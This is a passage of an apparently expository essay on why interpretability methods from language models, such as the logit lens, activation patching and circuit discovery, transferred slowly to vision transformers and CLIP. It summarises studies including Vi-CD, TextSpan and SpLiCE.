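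ViT neurons may be more polysemantic than CNN neurons in general, but the papers cited for this claim don't establish it. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that coordinates of a ViT's residual stream are harder to interpret than the units of a ResNet after ReLU. We would already expect this from the rotation argument. For MLP neurons, the better evidence is the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found at most a small difference.

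*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* contains good evidence that ViTs and CNNs compute similar things. Using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the researchers found curve detectors in an early layer of a ViT. Each responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover all angles, like the curve detectors in InceptionV1. The circuit behind one of them is also similar, with colour-contrast features combining into line detectors and line detectors combining into a curve detector. Searching the residual stream one coordinate at a time would probably have missed these features.

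### Language transformers have the same problem

This helps explain why the Circuits thread's methods stopped working well, but not why vision fell behind language. GPT-2's residual stream also has no preferred axes, its MLP neurons are often polysemantic, and its queries and keys can be rotated in the same way. Raghu and colleagues describe ViTs as operating "almost identically" to the transformers used for language. Researchers who moved from InceptionV1 to a language model therefore faced the same obstacle as those who moved to a ViT.

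Language researchers got around the lack of preferred axes with methods that don't depend on individual coordinates. The logit lens reads the whole residual vector, activation patching can replace a head's entire output, and sparse autoencoders search for directions instead of taking the axes as given. All three eventually worked on ViTs to some extent, but the logit lens took three years to reach them. Arbitrary axes were therefore probably not the main cause of the lag, since these methods should otherwise have helped vision researchers as soon as they helped language researchers.

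The architecture could still have contributed by erasing vision's early lead in interpretability. Much of the work on InceptionV1 depended on readable neurons and became less useful once the field switched to transformers. This would explain why vision and language were more evenly matched in 2021, but not why language then moved ahead. That later gap must come from a difference between vision and language transformers, such as what a token represents or how many tokens the model processes.

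## Why did language-model methods not carry over directly to images?

Language models take in and produce text, so a researcher can describe their intermediate states in the model's own vocabulary, change an input by swapping one word, and learn a lot from prompts of ten or twenty tokens. A ViT takes in image patches and produces a class label or just a vector. To use the logit lens, activation patching or circuit tracing on images, researchers first had to find substitutes for whichever of these advantages the method relied on.

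### Reading intermediate states without a vocabulary

A language model ends by multiplying its final state by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. If h_L is a token's residual vector after the last layer, L, and LN is a normalising step, the predicted probabilities are

y = softmax(LN(h_L) W_U)

The logit lens applies the same step to the state after an earlier layer, ℓ, as the textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains:

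y_ℓ = softmax(LN(h_ℓ) W_U)

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If a state halfway through the model gives high scores to "Paris" and "France", a researcher has a good idea of what the model has computed by then.

The lens assumes that intermediate states use the same directions as the final one. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists this assumption as the lens's main limitation. Where the assumption fails, the output is meaningless. This happens in language models too. In one example with the 32-layer GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21.

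A ViT classifier has a matrix of the same kind, E, but with 1,000 classes in place of 50,000 tokens. Vilas and colleagues multiplied it by each patch token x to get a score for every class, p = Ex. To judge the result, they looked at how many classes ranked above the correct one. If k classes out of |C| did, the patch scored

r = 1 − k/|C|

A score of 1 means that the correct class came first, and a random ranking would average about 0.5. The measure is lenient because a patch can score 0.95 with 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes ahead of the right one. A stricter measure is the share of patches that score exactly 1. In the last layer, this was 61 per cent for a ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches, 67 per cent with 16-pixel patches, and 73 per cent for a larger model with 24 layers. Training had applied the classifier only to the CLS token, never to the patch tokens.

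Vilas and colleagues tested where the patches got this information, using the ViT with 32-pixel patches. When they blocked attention between patches, the share of patches that ranked the correct class first fell from 61 per cent to 0.12 per cent, so a patch needs information from other patches to identify the class. Blocking the patches' attention to the CLS token made no difference. They then deleted every patch that showed the object. Of the remaining background patches, 39 per cent still ranked the correct class first, down from 56 per cent. The model had apparently learned which backgrounds go with which objects.

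An alternative to the lens is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict the class from a layer's states. In some layers, the probes identified the class more accurately than the lens did. But when the researchers removed patches one after another, the probes' scores didn't predict which patches the model relied on, while importance scores based on the model's own matrix did. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the lens had an advantage here even with only 1,000 labels.

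### What 1,000 labels leave out

Even when the lens works, it explains less of a ViT than of a language model. Each hidden unit of an MLP has input weights, which determine what it responds to, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. Many language models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so researchers can describe both sets of weights in words. For example, they found units that respond to references to TV shows and promote words such as "episode" and "season". In a ViT, the first matrix turns pixels into vectors, and the last turns vectors into class scores. Vilas and colleagues could describe what a unit promotes, but they left the question of what it responds to for future work.

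The Prisma library's "emoji logit lens" illustrates the shortage of labels. It applies the classifier to every patch and displays the top class as an emoji. For a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the last layer labelled the cat's patches "cat" and the toilet's patches "toilet", as if the model had divided the picture into objects. But Vilas and colleagues found that most background patches in the last layer took on the class of the main object, so this result may depend on ImageNet having classes for both things. Where ImageNet has no suitable class, the lens gives the nearest one. It labelled the middle of a green apple "bagel" and some children "abaya", a kind of robe.

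The emoji lens also worked badly in early layers. For the picture of the cat, the model's first recognisable prediction was a dog, just before block 9 of 12, and it changed to a cat one block later. This is probably partly because early layers deal with colours, edges and textures. The lens can't show that a layer has detected a curve, because no ImageNet class means "curve".

A self-supervised encoder such as DINO has no class labels. Joseph and colleagues list two other ways to interpret a visual state: measure how similar it is to other vectors, or use an image generator to draw it. The first is especially useful with CLIP because researchers can compare its image vectors with vectors for written descriptions.

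### Drawing a state instead of naming it

Diffusion Lens feeds a model's intermediate states to an image generator as if they were final outputs. Toker and colleagues designed it in 2024 for text encoders, where it produced meaningful pictures from the first layer. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) applied it to a large CLIP image encoder, using Kandinsky 2.2, a generator that can turn that encoder's output into a picture. The pictures began to resemble the input only around layer 30 of 48.

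Takatsuki and colleagues attribute this result to the difference between images and text. But the result also suggests that a shortage of labels isn't the only reason early layers are hard to read, since a picture can show a curve that has no class name. The generator had learned to draw from final outputs, so it may not be able to draw from the directions that early layers use.

Diffusion Lens also failed on individual heads. Language researchers handle this case with direct logit attribution, which multiplies one component's update by W_U instead of the whole residual vector. When Takatsuki and colleagues tried the equivalent with pictures, many heads produced similar images that had little to do with the input. They therefore developed Diffusion Steering Lens, which compares a head's output for the real photograph, x, with its output for random noise, x*, and exaggerates the difference:

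x_new = x* + α(x − x*)

They set α to 100 and run the model on noise, replacing the head's usual output with x_new. Every later head and MLP keeps its output from the original noise run, so the change can reach the final state only through the residual stream. The generator then produces an image from that final state.

To test the method, the researchers placed a flower over ordinary photographs and had a vision-language model pick out the heads whose drawings showed a flower. Switching off these heads, starting from the last layer, moved the encoder's output towards its output for the photograph without the flower. The effect was nearly as large as when they chose heads by measuring what each one did, and larger than when they chose heads at random. So the drawings contain information about what the heads contribute.

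The generated images are weaker evidence than a list of words from the logit lens. The researchers used eight ImageNet photographs, and they acknowledge that amplifying a head's output a hundredfold may change what it represents. The generator can also add details, as learned image models did in feature visualisation. The method only works on encoders that already have a trained generator.

Vision-language models offer another way to deal with the shortage of labels. LLaVA, for example, passes an image encoder's output to a language model, whose vocabulary researchers can then use as labels. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applies the logit lens to visual tokens from parts of the image that show a plate, a hat or a bowl. The results depend only on the picture, because these tokens can't attend to the question that follows them. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language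 Models* (2026) also uses the lens to connect image patches with words. However, the lens is applied to the internal states of the language model, not the image encoder.

### Changing one thing in a picture

Activation patching works best with two inputs that differ only in the thing under study. With text, a researcher can run a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The other words are the same and in the same places. In a GPT-style model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the internal states for "The capital of" are also identical.

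A dog in a photograph might cover 80 patches, and no single token represents it. If the second input is a photograph of a cat, the lighting, pose and background will probably differ too, and patching an activation may transfer any of these differences. Attention can also spread them across the whole image from the first layer.

Palit and colleagues dealt with this by corrupting the whole picture. For each image, they drew one sample of random noise and multiplied all 577 of BLIP's patch embeddings by it. After restoring a state, they measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability came back:

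recovery = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If the noise lowers the probability of "brown" from 0.8 to 0.2 and restoring a state raises it to 0.5, the recovery is 0.5.

This method's weakness is that the noise damages everything in the picture, so a state that restores "brown" may contain the cow's colour or only the information that there is a cow. The original causal tracing work on language models added noise only to the words naming the subject of a sentence. The strength of the noise was also somewhat arbitrary. Palit and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5 so that restoring the answer was neither trivial nor impossible. Stronger noise didn't always have a larger effect, and they couldn't explain why.

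They also left open why restoring states had a clear effect only in the last few layers. Perhaps BLIP doesn't use the picture until those layers, or perhaps they override what earlier layers did with it.

Żukowska and colleagues found a more precise way to corrupt images for Vi-CD, their version of automatic circuit discovery. One model outlines the object, and another fills the outlined area with plausible background, a step known as inpainting. For example, a photograph of a zebra on grass becomes a photograph of grass. The researchers took pairs of original and inpainted images from ForAug, a dataset published in 2025, and used 128 images per class that the model being studied had classified correctly.

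### How Vi-CD finds a circuit

Like ACDC, Vi-CD treats the model as a graph. The nodes include the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the final class scores. An edge runs from one node to a later one if the first can affect the second through the residual stream. To save computation, Vi-CD gives all the heads in a layer one shared input node, instead of giving each head its own edge from every earlier node. In ViT-Base, which has 12 heads per layer, this cuts the number of edges leading into attention by a factor of 12 and leaves about 2,000 edges in total. However, a circuit can then show only that information reached a layer's attention heads, not which head received it.

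Let x be the original picture and x̃ the inpainted one, and let r_u be what node u adds to the residual stream. The input to a later node v is

in(v) = Σ [i × r_u(x) + (1 − i) × r_u(x̃)]

The sum runs over all nodes u with an edge to v, and i is 1 if that edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the circuit contains only one edge into a certain MLP, from a head in layer 2. The MLP then receives that head's output for the photograph with the zebra, and every other node's output for the photograph without it.

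Vi-CD starts with all edges in the circuit and goes through them one at a time, switching each from the original signal to the inpainted one. If the score for "zebra" changes by less than a set threshold, Vi-CD removes the edge permanently and continues with the smaller circuit. Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold separately for each of the 20 classes they list, aiming to keep more than 80 per cent of the model's performance.

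The remaining edges should be faithful, meaning that the model does nearly as well with only the circuit as with all its edges. If M is a measure of performance, E the full set of edges and E_C the circuit, this requires

M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε

for some small ε. Żukowska and colleagues measured performance by classification accuracy, which is a different quantity from the score they used for pruning. This is a sensible precaution, because a circuit selected to preserve a certain number will almost inevitably do well on it.

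### How small are the circuits?

The researchers tested Vi-CD on an ImageNet-trained ViT-Base and on an OpenCLIP model of similar size. They compared it with random pruning and with two faster methods from language-model research, edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge instead of testing each one. EAP-IG is more accurate because it averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and original input.

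On ViT-Base, Vi-CD kept nearly all of the accuracy with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges (under about 200). EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than random pruning. Vi-CD also did best on OpenCLIP, where the faster methods had low accuracy until they kept a much larger share of the edges.

These results show that a small set of edges is enough to pass on the evidence that a zebra is present, but not that the other 90 per cent are unnecessary. Those other edges still carry signals from the inpainted photograph, including information about the grass. If the model partly recognises zebras by their surroundings, that information still reaches the output but can't appear in the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage because they wanted circuits for objects, but such a circuit only partly explains why the model output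 "zebra".

The researchers also measured accuracy only on pictures of the target class, so a circuit for zebras that always output "zebra" would score perfectly. They partly addressed this by combining the circuits for two classes and finding that the combined circuit could tell pictures of the two classes apart without further training.

Other results suggest that the circuits reflect something real about the model. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many edges, and the circuit for revolvers overlapped most with those for rifles. But the method doesn't find the same circuit every time. When the researchers repeated the search with different photographs of the same class, two circuits typically shared 60 to 80 percent of the edges found in either one. Edges from attention heads varied the most. The researchers interpret the variation as redundancy, with the model able to do the same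 job through several overlapping sets of connections. Some of the variation may be sampling error, because the circuits became more consistent as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128.

### Using a circuit against misleading text

Żukowska and colleagues also used Vi-CD to defend OpenCLIP against misleading text, such as the word "espresso" pasted onto a picture of something else. These image pairs needed no inpainting because the original was the picture with the word and the corrupted version was the same picture without it. The circuit therefore contained the edges through which the word affected the answer.

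For each component j in this circuit, the researchers calculated v_j, the average difference between its normalised outputs with and without the text. When the model processed a new picture, they removed some of this direction from the component's output h:

h_new = h − α × ReLU(c) × v_j

where c measures how much of v_j is present in h, and α sets the strength of the correction. The ReLU leaves h unchanged if it points away from v_j. The results below are averages over 13 words that had proved effective in attacks.

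| Where the text appeared | Attack success (%) | Accuracy with text (%) | Accuracy without text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Around the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The researchers chose α so that attack success would fall by 90 per cent. The accuracy columns are more informative than that fall because they show the correction's side effects. Correcting for text in the middle of the picture lowered accuracy on clean images by little more than one percentage point and restored about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack. Correcting for text around the border lowered accuracy on clean images more.

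The comparison with other edges matters more for interpretability because it is good evidence that Vi-CD had found connections that specifically carry the misleading text. Correcting the same number of random edges reduced attack success by a smaller amount and less consistently, and correcting edges outside the circuit sometimes made attacks more successful.

A second application gave a more mixed result. The RoCOCO benchmark adds words such as "rifle" to captions and tests whether a model wrongly matches the altered captions to harmless pictures. OpenCLIP made this mistake 11.7 per cent of the time, and about 5 per cent after the researchers corrected its circuits for weapons. But correcting random edges also lowered the rate, to about 9 per cent, so around 40 per cent of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

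### The cost of hundreds of patches

The nodes in a Vi-CD circuit are whole heads and MLPs, each of which may do many things at once. A more detailed circuit would connect individual features, such as "wheel" and "car", as language researchers do with sparse autoencoders. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* explains why the usual method requires so much computation on images.

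Suppose u is a feature in one layer and d a feature in the next. A common estimate of how much u affects the output through d is

I(u → d) = (rate of change of m with d) × (rate of change of d with u) × (u − u′)

where m is the score for the class of interest and u′ is the feature's median activation across the dataset. If u is 2 units above its median, d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and the score rises by 3 for each unit of d, then the estimated effect is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.

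The middle term takes the most computation. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the rate of change of one number with respect to every earlier value in the network. A feature has a separate activation at every token, and each activation needs its own backward pass. With T tokens and f features, tracing the connections into one layer takes on the order of T × f passes. For a ViT with 197 tokens and 1,000 features, that is 197,000 passes per layer for a single image. A ten-word prompt with the same number of features would need about 10,000.

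The cost falls dramatically if you only want to know how much one feature affects another across the whole picture. Let d_s be the activation of feature d at token s, and g_s the rate at which the class score changes with it. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

Σ g_s × (rate of change of d_s with u) = rate of change of (Σ g_s d_s) with u

with the g_s held fixed. The bracket on the right contains a single number, so one backward pass covers all the tokens at once. This leaves f passes per layer instead of T × f. The paper reports a speed-up of about 200 times, close to the number of tokens, which brought the calculation down to a few seconds per picture.

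Adding up the tokens also makes the circuit small enough for a person to follow. A single attention head has 197 × 197, or nearly 39,000, possible connections between tokens, and a diagram showing them for every feature would be unreadable. The researchers argue that adding up the tokens loses little information because many tokens contain similar features.

Adding up all the patches seems reasonable for a texture that covers half the picture, but less so for an object whose parts have a particular arrangement. In InceptionV1, the weights of the car detector showed that it responded to windows above wheels. A circuit that adds up all the patches can connect wheels to cars but can't show where the wheels have to be. It also leaves out how the attention heads moved the information, a limitation noted in the paper.

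Gradients in ViTs are also noisy, which makes estimates based on them less reliable. The researchers adapted an existing correction, which made their circuits up to 1.6 times more faithful. The noise may also be why EAP did so badly in the Vi-CD experiments. Vi-CD avoids the problem by testing every edge directly, but this is slow, and Żukowska and colleagues don't yet have an efficient way to run it on the largest models.

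### Which obstacles come from images themselves?

The number of tokens depends more on the model and the input than on whether the input is a picture. Tracing every token in a long document would take language researchers just as much work. They could usually choose a short prompt instead, while a ViT divides every picture into the same number of patches. But a ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches has only 50 tokens, fewer than many prompts, and such models existed from the beginning. The amount of work was a good reason not to trace thousands of features through a large ViT, but it didn't prevent simpler experiments on small ones.

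Building corrupted inputs is harder with images than with text, since removing an object cleanly takes good segmentation and inpainting. Better tools from other areas of computer vision have made much of this routine. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies image generators, uses the segmentation model SAM 3 to outline an object, then changes only the tokens inside the outline. Researchers in 2021 had no tools this good, which may have delayed circuit work on ordinary objects.

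But some experiments don't need inpainting. Researchers can make pairs for studying misleading text just by pasting a word onto a photograph, which was already possible when CLIP came out in 2021. Simple drawings, like those Olah's team used to test curve detectors, would also have worked. Researchers could therefore have found some vision circuits years before Vi-CD.

Adapting the logit lens to ViT classifiers was even easier. Vilas and colleagues needed only the model's own output matrix and a way to score the results, with no new tools or training. The difference between images and text therefore probably doesn't explain the three-year delay before anyone published this version.

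Joseph judged that many techniques carried over cleanly, but a year later Joseph and colleagues argued that vision needed specialised tools instead of adaptations of existing libraries. Both views can be right, because running an experiment on a ViT is similar to running one on a language model, but interpreting the result can be much harder.

That difficulty seems to come from images themselves. A language model's vocabulary exists before training and has words for most things people discuss. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that can appear in a picture, especially the shapes and textures represented in a ViT's early layers. An image generator can draw an internal state without naming it, but someone still has to work out which aspect of the drawing matters.

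## Why was CLIP easier to explain than other vision transformers?

CLIP comes closer than other image models to having a vocabulary, because its image and text encoders produce vectors in a shared space. The similarity between an image I and a text t is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(I, t) = M_image(I) · M_text(t) / (‖M_image(I)‖ × ‖M_text(t)‖)

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "An image of a dog" and "An image of a cat", then picking the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on those particular classes. A researcher can make the same comparison with a vector from inside the image encoder, provided it lies in the space shared by images and text, and can try any phrase instead of 1,000 fixed labels.

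### Neurons for a thing and its written name

In March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described neurons in CLIP that respond to the same idea in very different visual forms. One fires for a picture of a spider, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. The image encoder receives only pixels, so it must have learned to recognize the written word.

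OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the study, reports that feature visualisation and top-activating images were enough to interpret most of the neurons examined. But the encoder was RN50x4, an enlarged version of the CNN ResNet-50. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) also describes it as a ResNet-50. The study therefore continues the work on InceptionV1 and is not an early result on ViTs.

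Individual neurons also didn't account for everything CLIP could recognise. In photographs taken by OpenAI's researchers, it could often recognise San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that CLIP represented the city as a direction in its activation space or in some more complicated way.

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to name neurons in other networks. Their method has three steps:

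1. Use CLIP to score every image in a collection against every word in a list.
2. Record how strongly the neuron responds to each image.
3. Choose the word whose scores best match the neuron's responses, with a penalty for words that would fit almost any neuron.

Adding a concept to CLIP-Dissect takes only a new word, without the pixel-by-pixel labels that Network Dissection needed. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the last layer of a ResNet-50, where the correct label for each neuron is the name of its class. Its labels averaged 0.53 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. The researchers' main tests used ResNets, but they also showed examples from a ViT.

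### Splitting CLIP's output into parts

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used CLIP's text encoder to explain its own ViT. They treated the final CLS vector as a sum of residual-stream updates. CLIP multiplies that vector by a matrix P to move it into the space it shares with text. Leaving aside the normalising steps, which the researchers handle separately, this gives

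M_image(I) = P z₀ + Σ P a_l + Σ P m_l

where z₀ is the initial CLS vector, and a_l and m_l are what the attention and MLP of layer l add to it. Each term is itself a vector in the shared space, so a researcher can compare it with text.

The attention terms split further. Each head builds its update from all the tokens, so token i contributes

c(i, l, h) = P α_i W z_i

through head h of layer l. Here α_i is the CLS token's attention to token i, z_i is that token's state on entering the layer, and W is the head's combined value and output matrix. Adding up c over tokens gives one vector per head. Adding it up over layers and heads gives one vector per patch.

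To test which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over ImageNet, so that the terms no longer depended on the picture. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered the accuracy of a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, only from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent. Replacing the terms from all attention layers except the last four also made little difference. These tests measure only direct effects. An MLP that adds almost nothing useful to the model's output directly can still be essential if later heads use what it computes.

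### How TextSpan names a head

TextSpan is an algorithm that describes what varies in a head's output. It needs a pool of candidate texts, and Gandelsman and colleagues used 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Collect the head's output vectors for many images.
2. For each text, take the dot product of its vector with every output vector, and calculate the variance of the results.
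3. Select the text with the highest variance.
4. Remove that text's direction from the output vectors and from the remaining texts.
5. Repeat until the list is long enough.

The method uses variance because a text that matches every image equally well doesn't describe anything the head distinguishes. Step 4 prevents near-synonyms from filling the list. Suppose a head's outputs for three images are (4, 0), (0, 1) and (−4, −1), and the pool contains three texts:

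| Text | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector without "red" | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 10.7 | – | – |
| "dark red" | (0.8, 0.6) | 8.3 | (0, 0.6) | 0.24 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 0.67 | (0, 1) | 0.67 |

"Red" comes first. "Dark red" was a close second, but most of its direction has now gone, so TextSpan picks "round" next.

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on all 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. They kept only the part of each head's output that its 60 texts could express, and replaced the rest of the model's direct contributions with their averages. Accuracy was 72.8 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for the full model. This alone is a weak test, because a head in this model can write in only 64 independent directions, and 60 different texts cover most of them regardless of their content. A more informative result is that the ChatGPT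 descriptions beat both common English words and random directions at every list length tried, from 10 to 60.

Some of the lists have an obvious theme. The top texts for one head in layer 22 include "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads seem to specialise in colours, textures, letters or the place where a photograph was taken. The list for a counting head contains both "Image with six subjects" and "An image of the number 3", so this head may respond to both quantities and written numerals, as the Spider-Man neuron responds to both a spider and the word "spider".

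Many heads had no such theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no coherent role, that the pool of texts may lack the right descriptions, or that some heads make sense only in combination. When they noticed patterns such as colours, they also asked ChatGPT for more texts about them, so the pool favoured those themes.

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extended the analysis to six CLIP models, with ChatGPT naming each head's theme after seeing five hand-labelled examples. Entanglement, a measure of how much the heads' roles overlap, was lowest in the two large models, at 0.34 and 0.36, and between 0.44 and 0.54 in the four smaller ones.

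### Testing the labels

If a head's label is right, removing the head should have a predictable effect. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Models often mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird because they rely on the background. They replaced the output of each head they had labelled as dealing with location with its average, then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handled worst.

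| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Change without random heads (points) | Change without location heads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | +6.7 | +11.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | +10.0 | +25.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | −0.2 | +6.1 |

The random column is a demanding baseline because it gives the best of five attempts, each removing ten random heads. Removing the location heads did better for every model, which is good causal evidence for the labels. But random removal also produced 10 of the 25 points gained by ViT-L/14, whose accuracy rose to 72.9 per cent, and more than half of the gain for ViT-B/16. The largest model still reached only 43.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two kinds of bird.

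The researchers also used the vectors for individual patches to outline objects. They made a map of each image by taking the dot product of each patch's vector with the vector for "An image of a" followed by the class name. They then subtracted the average map for all ImageNet classes and kept the patches above a threshold. On the 4,276 outlined images that Chefer and colleagues used, this method had an overlap score of 54.5, compared with 47.5 for Chefer and colleagues' method on CLIP and 40.6 for attention rollout.

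Unlike attention maps, these maps depend on the value vectors and the text. But they still rely on late patch tokens, so a bright patch shows where the late heads read information that supports "dog", which may not be where the dog is.

### Neurons inside CLIP's vision transformer

The decomposition didn't explain the MLP neurons, because they have so little direct effect on the output. Switching them off isn't very informative either, since other neurons compensate. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead calculated what each neuron contributes to the output through later attention heads. Each neuron's indirect contribution mattered in fewer than 2 per cent of images and lay roughly along a single direction, which they could write as a combination of texts.

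Many neurons were polysemantic. For example, one neuron's texts included both "yacht" and "cabriolet". The researchers used such overlaps to find words that might mislead CLIP, then generated images from those words. CLIP mistook about 23% of the generated dog images for deer, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons. In four other tests, the attack worked only 5% to 8% of the time.

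### Turning an image vector into words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, left the model's internal parts aside and described its finished image vector. Their vocabulary contains 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in the captions of a large dataset. If C is the matrix of their text vectors and z the image vector, SpLiCE looks for weights w that minimise

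‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight zero or positive.

The first term makes the weighted sum of word vectors resemble the image vector. The second penalises the total weight, which drives most of the weights to zero and typically leaves 5 to 20 words. Bhalla and colleagues ruled out negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. For example, "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

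CLIP's image and text vectors also occupy separate regions of the shared space, even though training should bring them together. SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector before comparing them.

The method assumes that CLIP combines concepts roughly by addition. To check this, the researchers placed two pictures on one blank canvas and tried to reconstruct the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors. With ImageNet pictures, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a simple average, and the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real vector. So addition is a reasonable approximation, though it misses a fair amount.

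The descriptions can be surprisingly apt. SpLiCE describes the curly-coated retriever as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". It also associates monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch photographs in ImageNet's validation set contain purple flowers. Setting the weights for glasses to zero reduced accuracy at detecting glasses from 88 to 69 per cent but hardly changed accuracy at classifying gender.

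In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff, Sonia Joseph and colleagues (2026) trained a new model whose output is already sparse. They changed ordinary CLIP training in two ways, applying ReLU to the final vector so that no value could be negative and lengthening the vector from 768 to 55,296 numbers. Fewer than 1 per cent of these are active for a typical input. Most features respond to both pictures and text, so the researchers could name a feature by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and finding which activated it most. One feature responds to David Beckham, and another to British currency, buildings, food and city names.

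They also followed the features through training. The Beckham feature first responded to goatee beards and then to the actor Ryan Gosling. Researchers can rarely study such changes, because few developers publish intermediate versions of their models.

The sparse model classified images about as accurately as an ordinary model. It averaged 75.6 per cent on six tests, against 75.1 per cent for the ordinary model, although it was about a point worse on ImageNet itself. It was also worse at matching pictures with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because it concentrates on the main subject, whereas captions often mention several things. The longer output adds 14 per cent more parameters to the image encoder, which may account for some of the sparse model's performance. The features belong to a newly trained model, so they don't directly explain the CLIP models already in use.

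### Where the words run out

CLIP's training aligns only its final output with text, so there is little reason to expect the early layers to use the same directions. According to Joseph, the alignment may begin only around layer 9 of 12. This fits Gandelsman and colleagues' finding that attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest direct effects in a 12-layer CLIP model. Their later method follows neurons' effects through later attention heads, so it reaches further back, but the neurons with the largest effects were still in layers 8 to 10. Neither method explains how CLIP gets from pixels to the parts of objects.

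A fixed vocabulary also misses concepts it has no word for. SpLiCE did badly on ImageNet's animal species until the researchers added the class names, including "red-breasted merganser", to the vocabulary. Anyone with a specialised dataset can easily add words, but they have to think of which words to add.

The accuracy figures may understate the problem. Vectors rebuilt from SpLiCE's words classified images nearly as well as the original vectors, but were often no closer to the originals than vectors rebuilt from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the mismatch to "non-semantic" information such as lighting or camera angle, but some of it could be visual content that the model uses and that can't be described in one or two words. Classification accuracy can't show which explanation is right, because the classes are words.

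### Borrowing CLIP's vocabulary for other models

DINO has no text encoder, and its vectors don't lie in CLIP's space. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, tried to translate them. Their software first traces a model's computation backwards to split its output into contributions c_i from heads and MLPs. It then learns a linear map f_i for each component by minimising

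average of [1 − cos(Σ f_i(c_i), z_CLIP)] + λ Σ ‖f_iᵀf_i − I‖

where z_CLIP is CLIP's vector for the same picture. The first term requires the translated parts to add up to something close to CLIP's vector. Many different sets of maps could achieve this, including ones that give a shape head's output the meaning of a colour. The second term limits that freedom by keeping each map close to a rotation, which preserves the relative sizes of the features in a component.

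Balasubramanian and colleagues could check the translation on DeiT, a ViT trained on ImageNet, because it has its own class vectors. They used TextSpan to find the ten classes that best described each component, once with DeiT's own vectors and once after translation into CLIP's space. Only 18.5 per cent of the classes matched, or fewer than two in ten, compared with 8 per cent when they used a single map for all components. Some of the other classes nearly matched.

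Broader categories seem to work better. The researchers scored each component by how closely it tracked the model's overall representation of a property such as location or colour. They then averaged out the ten components most associated with location but not with birds. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose from 80.0 to 91.1 per cent for DINO, from 96.7 to 97.8 per cent for DINOv2 and from 73.3 to 81.5 per cent for DeiT. The researchers used the translation only to choose the components, and intervened in each model's own space. Since removing random heads had also helped CLIP on this dataset, the gains alone don't prove that the labels were right.

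In these models, particularly those trained on ImageNet, many components represented the same property, and in some of the larger models no single component represented it strongly. So even a perfect translation would not have produced a list with one role per head.

### Did researchers explain CLIP first?

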